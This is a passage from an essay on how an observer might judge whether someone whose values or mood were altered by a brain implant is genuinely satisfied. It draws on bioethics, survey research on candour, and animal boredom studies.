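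Pettigrew then describes a case in which the repair fails. Another man values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at only 12 and a life without the child at 8. He approves of adopting both before and after he does it, yet he has exchanged a life that he would have gone on valuing at 120 for one that he values at 12.

Ruth could be in the same position. She wanted the implant, and she would still choose to keep it today, because going back looks even worse to her than staying. She never presses the button. Her earlier preference, her present preference and her behaviour all agree, yet almost everything in her life has lost most of its value to her. An observer who checked only whether she had wanted the implant would miss this loss. Comparing her life with the whole page is more likely to reveal it.

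Pettigrew's own solution is to average a person's values over his earlier and later selves. Suppose the man gives three-quarters of the weight to his current values and a quarter to his future ones. In the first case, parenthood scores 38 and a child-free life 12, and the nudge was legitimate if he still favours parenthood when he takes the average again afterwards. In the second case, parenthood scores 99 and a child-free life 120, so the nudge was wrong.

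That last result is worrying for applying the method to implants. With those weights, parenthood wins in the first case as soon as the later self values it at more than 24, and a device that acts on mood may be able to produce a high value directly. An implant that flattened everything Ruth valued would fail the averaging method, but one that made her enthusiastic about lying on the sofa might pass.

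### The happy patient

In 2007 the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, a pioneer of deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders, described a case to a Dutch newspaper. His team had operated on a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. At one setting of the stimulator her compulsions were no better, but she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. Denys refused, told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. He thought it would be dangerous for doctors to start trading in happiness.

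The ethicist Maartje Schermer doubts that the goals of medicine can answer the question. On some theories, health includes the ability to reach one's vital goals, and happiness could be one of them. Doctors also perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe beta blockers for stage fright. She thinks it is more useful to ask whether the stimulation was good for the patient and whether the patient's request was autonomous.

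Schermer thinks the patient's well-being probably hadn't improved. The electric current caused her happiness, but she had no reason to be happy, because nothing in her circumstances had got better. Applying Sumner's conditions, Schermer expects that a patient who knew where her mood came from, and knew that her compulsions remained, would probably conclude that the mood didn't really make her life more satisfying. But Schermer allows that a patient might know all this and still judge that her life went better with the stimulation, if the alternative was to be disabled, depressed and anxious. In that case, Schermer concludes, the stimulation does improve her well-being, and a doctor who insisted that she go on suffering might be paternalistic.

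Schermer thinks the request could be autonomous, even though the patient made it under stimulation, as long as the patient was able to weigh the relevant facts. A doctor still doesn't have to grant it, because respect for autonomy protects patients from treatment they don't want but doesn't entitle them to any treatment they ask for. Overall, Schermer thinks switching off the device was probably justified.

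Whether the happy setting served the patient's earlier values depends on which of two fair descriptions of them we use. She agreed to brain surgery to treat her compulsions, and by that standard the setting failed. But she presumably wanted to lose the compulsions because they made her miserable, and the misery had gone. Only she could have said before the operation whether losing the compulsions or the misery mattered more to her, and few people would think to say this.

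### Approval before or after

Schermer's view of the request depends on a position she shares with the philosopher David DeGrazia and with Bublitz and Merkel, which gives authority to the person's judgement after the change. A person's new traits are authentic if the person identifies with them, understands how they came about and approves of that process. In a separate work, Merkel and colleagues require the person to approve before the change takes place.

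Later approval has the advantage of being based on experience. According to *Dresser*, a report from the University of Virginia School of Law, people who write directives may not envision how they would experience life with dementia, and the same must be true of many people who are about to have their mood altered. Requiring prior approval would also rule out unexpected benefits, such as the happiness of Denys's patient, which nobody had predicted.

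A person's later approval of a change is poor evidence against inertia. Requiring her to understand how she changed protects her from deception, but not from an implant that has stopped her from minding the change.

Ruth agreed to the intervention before it began, so the implant can't have influenced her agreement. But she had agreed whether she later became satisfied or inert, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her agreement becomes evidence only when an observer compares what she agreed to with what she got. If her cello has stayed in its case for a year, that counts against the company if she wanted to be less anxious so that she could practise more, but much less if she just wanted to be less anxious.

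Schermer says it would be reassuring to have a person's approval both before and after the implant, although she doesn't think autonomy requires it. Approval at both times is better evidence of real satisfaction than approval at only one, since someone whom the implant has changed in ways she never wanted will often lack the earlier approval. However, Pettigrew's unhappy parent approves both before and after.

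### How much values drift on their own

A mismatch between Ruth's page and her present life means little until we know how much people's values change when nobody intervenes. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. Two years later, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 of them their own statements. Of these, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, and 46.8% edited it when given the chance. The average edit was 121 single-character changes, which the researchers consider small, though it is about the length of a short sentence. Of the themes they identified in the preferences, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

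This suggests that broad statements of what people want can last for a couple of years, but there are three reasons for caution. People who see their own words may be inclined to agree with them. How an AI system should behave is also a narrower question than how to live. The participants were also exposed to influence during the two years, since the share who used AI language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

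Judgements about particular cases are much less steady. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many dependent children they had, their years on the waiting list and their drinking before diagnosis. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't remember them. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time. They were least consistent on the harder pairs, where some considerations favoured each patient.

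The choices that matter most in Ruth's case are of this harder kind. She may value both music and calm as much as ever and still choose differently between them on different days. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the implant has changed her.

Keswani and colleagues also found that many participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. The researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these people had worked out what mattered to them or had grown tired and taken shortcuts. Similarly, if Ruth's page listed three ambitions and she now cared about only one, an observer couldn't tell from that change whether she had become clearer about what she wanted or had lost some of her drive. Asking for her reasons would help more than asking her to choose again.

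Random variation also pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. In the earlier figures, 70% of satisfied people and 30% of inert people live by their effortful values. If 15% of comparisons give the wrong answer because the person wrote her page on an unusual day, an observer would see a match in 64% of satisfied people and 36% of inert people. The ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.8, and a match would raise the estimate from 50% to 64% rather than 70%. If Ruth wrote several pages over a few months before the intervention, the observer could see how much she normally varies and discount changes of that size.

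### Comparing with a baseline

Even a perfect record describes only Ruth's starting point. She would have changed in some way during the year without the implant. The baseline in the limit on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose allows for this. Their formula takes the average state of people's preferences at a given time under the system, takes the average at the same time under the baseline, and measures the distance between them:

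influence at time t = distance(average preferences with the system at t, average preferences under the baseline at t)

One limit applies to this distance at every step, and another to the sum of the distances over the whole period.

Suppose Ruth's commitment to music was 8 out of 10 before the implant and is 5 now. She has dropped 3 points from her earlier score. But if similar people without the implant typically drop to 6 over a year, because lessons are expensive and practising scales is dull, she is only 1 point below where she would be expected to be without it.

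The baseline is even more useful when a person's values haven't changed. Suppose Ruth's attachment to her dull job was 4 before the implant and is still 4, while the attachment of comparable people without implants fell to 1 and they resigned. Comparing Ruth with her earlier self shows no change, but she is 3 points above the baseline, which suggests that she would probably have resigned without the implant. Inertia often consists of changes that fail to occur, so a method that treats "no change" as harmless will miss much of it.

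Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. For Denys's patient, that baseline would be continued illness, so a complete cure would count as a large and suspicious influence.

An observer has to estimate Ruth's baseline from other people. The company could give the implant to a randomly chosen half of its applicants at once and to the other half a year later, then compare the two groups. This would give a good estimate of the average effect, but the average might not move if the implant made half of its users devoted to their music and the other half indifferent. The distance from the baseline also doesn't show the direction of the change. A large distance could reflect recovery from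 a long depression as well as inertia, so the observer can use it to decide where to look but needs other evidence to judge satisfaction.

### How an intervener could steer the record

If somebody else keeps the page, the company can't alter what Ruth wrote before it had any influence on her, and few other kinds of evidence have this protection. But the company may have supplied the questions, and the way a question is asked can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two carry the same information. People also express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A company questionnaire could ask Ruth how much she would like to stop worrying, and never mention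 music or her brother. Induced inertia would then satisfy every preference she stated, even though she had answered sincerely.

Interpreting a person's earlier values gives an intervener a second opportunity to bias the comparison. According to the University of Virginia School of Law report, advance directives are often brief and lack specific advice, so they may not accurately reflect what patients want. Ruth's page has the same weakness. She wrote that she wanted to make up with her brother. If the implant has stopped the quarrel from bothering her, the company might claim that she is at peace with him, though they haven't spoken for a year. If the company asks Ruth to make the comparison herself, her altered mood may lead her to accept this reading, in which case the signal shares a cause with her cheerfulness after all.

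Reading such a record correctly is hard even for an interpreter with no stake in the answer. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, each participant's demographic details, statement about AI and description of their own values. They then showed it four conversations that the participant had held with different AI models, and asked it to rank the conversations as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings about the favourite 68.8% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a few sentences about someone's values may not reveal which conversation they would prefer.

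In the same study, participants chose replies from a model that had a description of them in its instructions less often (17.7% of trials) than replies from a generic model with no information about them (22.0%). This is weaker evidence of misreading, because the model with the description wrote shorter replies, which explains much of the difference.

Ruth could leave less room for interpretation by writing down in advance what would count as failure. She might write that something has gone wrong if she hasn't played for three months and doesn't care. She could also list changes she would welcome, and ask a friend with no connection to the company to compare her later life with what she wrote. She would fail this test even if she had good reasons for giving up music, so the friend should treat a failure as a reason to ask her what she does with her evenings now, and why.

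## Range of pursuits and interest in new things

A satisfied person usually keeps starting things, varying them and taking an interest in what is new. An inert person tends to do less and less, or to do one thing at the expense of everything else. Ruth might tell the friend that she grows vegetables, sings in a choir and is reading about bees, or she might say that she mostly watches television. She isn't playing the cello either way, but the first answer is better evidence of satisfaction. An observer can look for this difference even if nobody recorded Ruth's earlier values, and even if she had good reasons for changing them.

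### What to count

An observer could measure how many activities Ruth has, how varied they are, how many she started herself, or how often she responds when someone offers her something new. These measures can give different results. If a neighbour drove her to six different classes a week, she would have many varied activities without having started any of them.

Research on ageing often measures number and variety. *Activity diversity is associated with the prevention of frailty*, a study of older adults, used a questionnaire about 20 daily activities. It counted the activities each person did at least once a week, added up how often they did them, and calculated how evenly they spread their efforts:

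evenness = −(1 / log 20) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's activity that goes to activity i. Someone who does only one thing scores 0, and someone who divides her activity equally among all 20 scores 1. Dividing it equally among eight gives 0.69, and between two gives 0.23. In practice, this score may add little to a simple count of activity types. Luo, Moulder and colleagues (2024), in *Activity Diversity and Well-Being in Daily Life*, report a correlation of 0.98 between an evenness measure and such a count in their data.

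Neither number shows who started the activities. The Lille Apathy Rating Scale, a patient interview, is better at this. *Disentangling the Role of Working Memory in Parkinson's Disease* describes its separate scores for everyday productivity, interests, taking the initiative and novelty-seeking.

An experiment in a waiting room shows that counting people's activities can be misleading. Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, studied 14 healthy people and 14 people with a form of frontotemporal dementia that almost always causes apathy. They furnished the room with games and with the food, drinks, magazines and music that each person liked, encouraged the person to explore and settle in, and filmed the first seven minutes. The healthy people explored the room and then settled into sustained activities. The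 patients were inactive most of the time, and explored less efficiently when they did. Yet the researchers recorded 31 instances of sustained activity among the patients and 28 among the healthy people.

Poor exploration was also associated with disinhibition and trouble planning and controlling behaviour, so it doesn't measure apathy alone. Because the researchers encouraged everyone to explore, the experiment didn't test whether people would explore without encouragement.

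### When one reward crowds out the rest

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes an extreme case of narrowing in a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, especially when she left it on at 75% of maximum strength and added short bursts at full strength.

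The Mind Hacks blog post *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the doctors' account of what followed. At her worst, the woman stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get more current, despite several earlier episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years the doctors described, she also had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.

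Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports that she lost all interest in her husband and children, and that her family pressed her to get help. Asking how she spent her days would have revealed this loss of interest. Because she controlled the dial, an observer who looked only at whether she gave up the stimulation might have counted her as satisfied. But severe pain can also shrink a person's life, so an observer would need to know what she did before she had the electrode.

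Constant use does not show that she enjoyed it either. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a study of two patients, found that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Doctors treat a narrowing range of activities as one sign of addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, including giving up or cutting back important social, work or leisure activities because of the substance. The cause matters, because new parents also give up many activities. A diagnosis requires only two of the eleven criteria, so a person can be addicted and still have a full social life.

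Narrowing can also take time to appear. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* explains that stimulating the brain's reward circuits may at first make many things more attractive, and that with experience the wanting can narrow to a few of them. It cites a woman with Parkinson's disease who began brain stimulation while taking medication. In the first few weeks she was euphoric and talkative, fell in love with two neurologists, and tried to hug and kiss people. Later she developed a persistent shopping addiction. An observer who visited in the third week would have seen someone with wide interests, so anyone checking on Ruth should look at her pursuits several times over the year.

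### The mink experiment

Craving leaves a person with one strong interest, while apathy weakens all of their interests. Boredom can look like apathy, because a bored person may also lie on the sofa all afternoon. *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (Meagher and Mason, 2012) gives a way to tell these states apart in animals that can't describe how they feel.

The study used 29 mink, about ten months old, on a university research farm. For the previous seven months, 16 of the mink had lived in bare wire cages with a nest box. The other 13 had the same kind of cage and a tunnel to a second one, twice as wide, with shelves, toys and running water to wade in. The second cage also got new objects every month.

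Over eight days, the researchers presented ten stimuli, placing each on or near the cage and observing the mink for five minutes. Four were meant to be unpleasant: a puff of air, the silhouette of an eagle, the smell of bobcat urine and a glove that handlers used. Four had no obvious meaning for a mink: a plastic bottle, a maraca, a peppermint scent and a scented candle. The other two were meant to be rewarding: a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and, for males only, the faeces of a female. The researchers measured how quickly each mink touched the object, how long it stayed in contact and how long it faced the object. The eagle moved above the cage, out of reach, so they measured only how long the mink faced it.

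Meagher and Mason worked out beforehand how mink in three states should behave. An apathetic mink should show little interest in anything. A mink with anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, should lose interest in rewards but react normally to threats. A bored mink should be unusually interested in everything, even unpleasant things, because any stimulation is better than none.

The mink from bare cages touched objects of every kind sooner. They also spent longer facing and touching them, although when the objects were compared by category, this difference was statistically significant only for those with no obvious meaning. When the researchers dropped the categories and analysed the objects individually, the mink from bare cages showed more interest on all three measures. In separate tests they ate more treats, though this result did not meet a stricter statistical standard. They ate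 no more ordinary food than the others, so hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. The results fit boredom and contradict apathy.

Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, repeated the experiment with 20 males and a slightly different set of objects. Mink from bare cages again spent more time in contact with the objects, but they didn't approach them sooner or eat more treats. Most of the males had just spent ten days with regular chances to mate, which the researchers suspect had made them less bored. For rats and mice, the systematic review *Bored at home?* covered 33 publications on novelty-seeking and found no clear effect of better housing, partly because many of the tests also measure general activity.

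### What contentment would predict

Meagher and Mason's table of predictions has no row for contentment, the state that matters most for Ruth. A contented animal isn't short of stimulation, so it has no need to investigate everything, but it can still enjoy some things and fear others. It should therefore be selective. The last row below is an inference from this, and the others are theirs.

| State | Unpleasant things | Neutral things | Rewarding things |
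|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Low interest | Low interest | Low interest |
| Anhedonia | Normal | Low interest | Low interest |
| Boredom | High interest | High interest | High interest |
| Contentment | Normal, including wariness | Brief curiosity | Normal or high interest |

(Meagher and Mason's text predicts that anhedonia reduces interest only in rewards, while their table also has it reducing interest in neutral things.)

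The mink with additions to their cages are the closest to a contented group, since earlier research found that mink value these additions and are less stressed with them. They were slower to investigate than the mink from bare cages, and the only three mink that slept through much of a test came from this group. But they watched the moving toothbrush just as intently, whereas a truly apathetic mink should have ignored it.

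Strong interest in new things therefore isn't the best sign of satisfaction. The bored mink showed the most interest, and an observer who gave Ruth a point for every new thing she tried might rank a bored Ruth above a contented one.

A further difficulty is that the experiment compared two groups with each other. On most measures, one group was more interested than the other, which we would expect whether bored mink were compared with contented ones or normal mink with apathetic ones. Meagher and Mason could favour boredom because they had separate evidence that the larger cages were better for mink. An observer has no such evidence about Ruth's implant. If she is less interested in new things than she was a year ago, the implant may have made her apathetic, or it may have relieved her boredom, since she was restless and had a dull job.

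To find out, a friend could offer Ruth a ticket to hear a cellist she has always admired, a leaflet about a local museum, and an evening with a cousin she can't stand. If Ruth takes the ticket, glances at the leaflet and finds an excuse to avoid the cousin, she is probably contented. If she is bored, she might accept all three. If she says she doesn't mind either way, and sounds the same about the ticket as about the cousin, the friend should worry.

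### Stillness alone

Without offers like these, it is hard to tell what inactivity means. Hintze, Maulbetsch and colleagues (2020), in *Doing nothing and what it looks like*, observed 288 young female cattle on nine Austrian farms and found that they were inactive more of the time on the more intensive farms, where they had less room and less to do. Hintze and colleagues point out that animals also keep still when they are relaxed, have just eaten or are basking in the sun, so inactivity isn't necessarily a bad sign. Even in a poor environment, an animal may be still just because it has nothing else to do.

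The researchers recorded the animals' head, ear and eye positions to try to distinguish these kinds of stillness. Inactive cattle on pasture were most often standing with their ears forward, while those on the other farms were most often lying down with their ears back. In both cases their heads were up and their eyes open. It isn't clear whether these differences reflect how the animals felt, and the study was exploratory, with no formal statistical tests.

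Stillness in mice can be a bad sign. Trevarthen, Resasco and colleagues (2024), in *An exploration of the postural, location- and social contact- related sub-characteristics*, studied mice that were motionless with their eyes open. Mice in barren cages do this more, and the team had already found that better housing and the antidepressant venlafaxine each reduce it, as we would expect if it were a sign of something like depression. In the 2024 study, the mice did it mostly in their nests. Keeping still in contact with a cage mate best matched the team's predictions, though a casual observer might have mistaken it for comfort. The samples were small, so this last finding is uncertain.

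In mink, by contrast, lying awake seemed at first to go with boredom. In both experiments described above, mink that lay awake more were more interested in new objects on some measures. But the link was inconsistent, and some mink that never lay awake were still very interested. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021) later found, in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, that the extra exploration fell quickly once mink had better housing, but was unrelated to lying awake.

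If the company's data show that Ruth spends four hours a day on the sofa, we can't tell much from that alone about how she is. Knowing what gets her up would help more.

### Narrow lives that go well

Even among people who are doing well, variety seems to have little to do with mood. Luo and colleagues asked 129 retired people in Switzerland, seven times a day for about two weeks, what they were doing and how they felt. Participants reported an average of 3.8 kinds of activity a day. People with more varied days were no happier than the others, and on average people were no happier on their own more varied days, once the analysis allowed for which activities they did. The kind of activity mattered more. Sport, walks and time with others went with better moods.

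An American study of 793 adults, summarised in *Time-Use and Mental Health in Older Adults*, was more favourable to variety. Older people with more diverse activities had higher psychological well-being, which concerns things like purpose in life rather than moods. The Swiss results suggest that an observer shouldn't infer much from the difference between four activities a day and three. They don't show that a collapse in someone's activities is harmless, because the Swiss retirees were mostly healthy and probably few of them were inert.

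Some people do fewer things because they have chosen what matters most. *A Diverse Life Is a Better Life?* (Lin and Fung, 2023) describes a long-running debate between the theory that ageing well depends on concentrating on fewer areas of life and the theory that diverse activities give people knowledge and purpose. Social life can narrow in a similar way. *Selective Narrowing of Peripheral Social Networks Predicts Poor Long-Term Cognition* (Liao, Shavit and Carstensen, 2019) cites research in which older people kept fewer distant acquaintances and had better daily emotional experiences, perhaps as a result. Judging by its title, the same narrowing may harm thinking and memory later on.

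When a retiree is tired, it helps to look at what she gave up first. If she left the residents' committee but still sees her grandchildren, she is probably saving her energy for what she values. If she stopped seeing the grandchildren she adores and kept only the television, she seems to be choosing what takes the least effort.

A devoted specialist may look narrow only because the observer's categories are too broad. A professional cellist who practises six hours a day would report one main activity on a questionnaire. But she may be learning a new concerto, trying a different bow and arguing with her pianist about tempo. If she began to play the same three pieces every day without caring how they sounded, her life would become much narrower, but her answers wouldn't change.

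A contemplative monk is the hardest case. He prays, works and eats at fixed hours marked by a bell, and he may have spent years learning not to chase after new things. He does badly on number, variety, initiative and response to novelty, yet he may be deeply satisfied. Unlike Portenoy's patient, he can explain why he chose this life, and keeping to it takes effort. An inert monk might behave the same way while the bell worked, but if it broke he might stay in bed, whereas the satisfied monk would probably still get up to pray.

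In all these cases, an observer who sees a narrow life should ask how it became narrow before treating it as evidence of inertia.

### Busy lives that don't

Mania causes the opposite error. Its symptoms include a surge in purposeful activity, and someone who is manic may start a business, learn two languages and talk to strangers on the train. She may do well on every measure of range while spending her savings and hardly sleeping. If an intervention caused the mania and she feels too wonderful to want it to stop, she is inert in the sense used here, however busy she is. An implant can cause mania, as stimulation did in the man with Parkinson's disease.

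In the earlier invented figures, 80% of satisfied people and 32% of inert people kept a wide range of pursuits, so seeing a wide range raised an observer's estimated probability that Ruth was satisfied from 50% to 71%. Now suppose that a quarter of inert people are manic, and that 95% of them have a wide range, compared with 32% of the other inert people. Then 48% of all inert people have a wide range, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7, and the observer's estimate rises only to 63%.

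The observer can recover some of this by checking what happens to the things Ruth starts. A satisfied person drops some projects, finishes others, and slows down when she is tired or short of money. A person with mania tends to start many things but rarely goes back for a second lesson.

### Filling someone's calendar

An intervener can easily manipulate the number and variety of a person's activities. The company could add a scheduling service to Ruth's app that books a pottery class, reminds her an hour before and sends a car. This might work even on someone with severe loss of initiative, like the patient LD, since prompting can temporarily restore activity in people with his syndrome. Suppose the service raises the share of inert people with a wide range of pursuits from 32% to 75%, while the share of satisfied people with such a range stays at 80%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.07,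 so seeing a wide range of pursuits raises the observer's estimate that a person is satisfied only from 50% to 52%.

Things that Ruth starts without a prompt are better evidence. An observer could ask the company to turn off the bookings and reminders for a month and see what she does. If 70% of satisfied people and 20% of inert people started something of their own in that time, seeing Ruth do so would raise the estimated probability that she is satisfied to 78%. Some satisfied people would fail this test because they are forgetful or have always relied on others to make plans, so it is fairer to compare Ruth with how she behaved before the implant than with the average user.

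The company could still influence what looks like her own idea, for example by showing her pictures of cellos until she takes hers out one evening. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes the brief peak of desire that a reward cue can trigger from wanting based on a goal, memories and what a person expects her actions to achieve. Ruth may only have responded to the cue if she plays for ten minutes after seeing a picture, but she more likely has a goal if she then buys new strings, finds a teacher and practises the difficult bars for weeks.

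Turning off reminders can't protect against an implant that acts directly on drive. If the company learned that observers valued initiative, it could adjust the current until Ruth started more things, whether or not they did her any good. Pushing too far might cause mania, which a friend would probably notice, but a small increase in drive could be hard to tell from recovery.

Whoever chooses a new offer can also manipulate the response to it. In the mink experiments, very attractive or frightening objects drew attention from nearly all the animals, whatever their housing. A company that wanted Ruth to look engaged could offer her a free holiday, which even someone who had lost interest in most things might accept. A friend would learn more by offering her a spare seat at a performance of the Bach suites on a wet night across town.

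## Candid reports to trusted people

On the way home from the Bach suites, the friend could ask Ruth whether she is glad she got the implant. If Ruth says yes, her answer could mislead in two ways. She may be hiding what she feels, perhaps because her employer paid for the implant and likes her calmer. Or she may be sincere, but the implant may have altered her feelings or the standards she judges them by. Ruth will answer candidly if she trusts the friend completely, but that solves only the first problem.

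### Why people hide what they want

The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of hiding "preference falsification." Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions of a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what she conveys to others. She falsifies her preference when she chooses a public one that differs from her private one.

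Kuran treats this as a trade-off between getting the outcome one wants, being well thought of and speaking one's mind. People falsify their preferences when the gain in reputation outweighs the losses on the other two. In a national dispute, one person's statement hardly affects the outcome, but what Ruth says could affect her treatment, because a clinic that believes she is well won't adjust her implant. We should therefore expect her to hide serious distress mainly when the pressure is strong or when she doesn't think the clinic would help. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, observes that it largely takes these three motives as given. The theory explains why someone might hide her feelings, but not how many people do.

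People can also falsify their preferences through their actions. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), Kuran points out that someone may join a riot only because he thinks it dangerous to stay out, not because he wants a change of government. Similarly, Ruth may want to press the undo button but leave it alone because her employer would notice. In the earlier example with three equally common groups, a year without a press left only a 5% chance that Ruth was discontented. If social pressure kept 60% of discontented people from pressing the button, that chance would be 24%. A private conversation is the obvious way to find people who are discontented but afraid to press it.

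### How much privacy changes the answer

From 1996, a large British survey asked workers to rate their job satisfaction out of 7 both aloud to an interviewer and on a paper form. Conti and Pudney (2008), in *If you're happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found that the two ratings were identical in 45% of cases. The spoken rating was one or two points higher in 39% and one or two points lower in 13%. The form labelled only the two ends of its scale, which explains some of the difference. Conti and Pudney can't tell whether people overstated their satisfaction aloud or understated it on paper.

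The two methods also gave different results for changes in satisfaction. Among people whose written rating fell from one year to the next, only 52% told the interviewer that their satisfaction had fallen, and 10% said it had risen. A company that monitored Ruth by interviewing her every year could easily miss a decline in her satisfaction.

An audience can raise or lower the satisfaction people report. Women gave higher spoken ratings when children were in the room, but lower ones when their partner was there. Conti and Pudney speculate that people avoid looking too satisfied in front of a partner they bargain with over who does what. Ruth might likewise play down her contentment to a brother who thinks the implant is cheating.

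People also don't always give gloomier answers to a more distant listener. *Happy Talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2015) compared first interviews in another British survey and found that average life satisfaction was 7.80 out of 10 by telephone and 7.30 face to face. Telephone respondents were about ten years older on average, and the difference shrank to 0.26 after adjustment for age and other characteristics. *Survey Design and the Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing* (Holford and Pudney, 2015) used random assignment and found that the interview method and question design affected reported satisfaction, particularly among women. Even listing the answers vertically instead of horizontally made a large difference. So if Ruth reports an 8 to the company and a 7 to her friend, the friend shouldn't conclude that she is hiding something.

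### What the answer could cost

Larger differences appear when an honest answer could embarrass the speaker or offend someone they depend on. Desborough, Butters and colleagues (2008), in *Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice*, randomly assigned patients at an English medical practice to return a form about a new medicine either to the practice or to an independent researcher. Both groups reported the same satisfaction, but 12.7% of those writing to the researcher admitted altering their dose, compared with 3.8% of those writing to the practice. Fewer than half of the patients replied, and this was a secondary comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

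Both groups in that trial filled in their forms at home, which may be why their satisfaction didn't differ. In Madagascar, people answered on their way out of the clinic or in a household survey. Glick (2009), in *How reliable are surveys of client satisfaction with healthcare services?*, found that people leaving the clinic were much too positive about how staff had treated them, but not about the building and supplies.

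*Does courtesy bias affect how clients report on objective and subjective measures* (Hameed, Ishaque and colleagues, 2018) compared women in Pakistan interviewed at family planning services with others interviewed at home within three days. At small local centres, 70% of women interviewed on site were satisfied with all six aspects of their care, against 63% of those interviewed at home. At temporary camps, answers about staff behaviour went the other way. Only 16% of women interviewed on site said that staff had met all four standards of courtesy and privacy, against 76% of those interviewed at home. One explanation is that women interviewed at the camps didn't expect to see the same staff again and so felt free to criticise them. The after-effects of anaesthesia may also have affected their memory.

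These results suggest that the friend should ask about specific things Ruth might not want the company to know. Asking "Have you ever turned it down without telling the clinic?" will probably reveal more than asking her for a score.

Even in private, people may not be candid if they worry about the listener. The psychologists Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 547 therapy clients whether they had lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% had done so at least once, and 54% had lied about how bad they felt. SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, reports that 29% had pretended to find therapy more effective than they did. Ruth could do the same with a doctor who was proud of her progress.

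*When the clinician becomes the manager* (2026) cites a study in which 70% of clients who hid suicidal thoughts from their therapist feared practical consequences, mainly being sent to hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. If the clinic removed the implant whenever a patient complained of a side effect, patients who craved the stimulation would have a strong reason to say everything was fine.

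### Asking people alone

Doctors and nurses face an extreme version of this problem with coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through isolation, surveillance and threats. The World Health Organization's 2013 guidelines on partner violence make a private setting a minimum requirement for asking about it. A controlling partner may answer for the patient, question her afterwards or punish her for what she said, and the question may warn him that someone suspects him. If he is in the room, a frightened woman and a contented one are both likely to say things are fine at home. If 90% of frightened women and 95% of contented ones say so, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, the same as for Ruth's unused button.

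Seeing the patient alone removes only one reason for silence. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two large online samples. In each, about 42% of the people who had experienced abuse had not told their clinician. Among people who had hidden abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts from their clinician, more than 70% gave embarrassment as a reason.

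A loving relative can have the same effect as a threatening one. *Deep brain stimulation and suicide attempts in treatment-resistant patients* (D'Imperio and Ienca, 2024) describes a 66-year-old woman with a degenerative disease whom deep brain stimulation had failed to help. She attempted suicide, and her husband mistook this for a worsening of her illness. She asked the doctors not to tell him the truth. After another attempt, she told hospital psychiatrists that she had been convinced for months that she was dying, while her devout husband still hoped she would recover. She came to value these conversations, asked for more, and said that nobody had asked before what lay behind her suffering. She needed someone to ask, as did LD, the patient who reported emptiness only when his doctors questioned him.

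### When the standards change

People who hide how they feel can also be sincerely mistaken about it. In *Deterioration in mental health* (2026), patients described concealing their distress from others as part of a wider loss of contact with their own experience. Someone who has told everyone for a year that she is fine may no longer be sure what her honest answer would be.

Quality-of-life researchers study a more specific way that sincere reports can mislead, called response shift. The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues described it in 1979, in research on training courses. After a course, people often understood a skill better and realised that they had overrated themselves beforehand. Their before and after ratings used different standards, so the difference between them was a misleading measure of progress. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three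 kinds of response shift in people's ratings of their health and lives.

Suppose Ruth rated her life 5 out of 10 before the implant and rates it 8 now. Her standard may have changed, so that she now rates an uneventful evening 8 instead of 5 (recalibration). Her priorities may have changed, so that sleep matters more to her and music less (reprioritisation). Or her idea of a good life may have changed, from one with close ties and hard-won achievements to one without worry (reconceptualisation). In each case she could truthfully say 8 even if nothing in her life had improved except her mood.

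Response shift isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who becomes disabled may discover that a good life requires less than she used to believe, and rate her life highly as a result. But an implant could produce the same rating without her learning anything.

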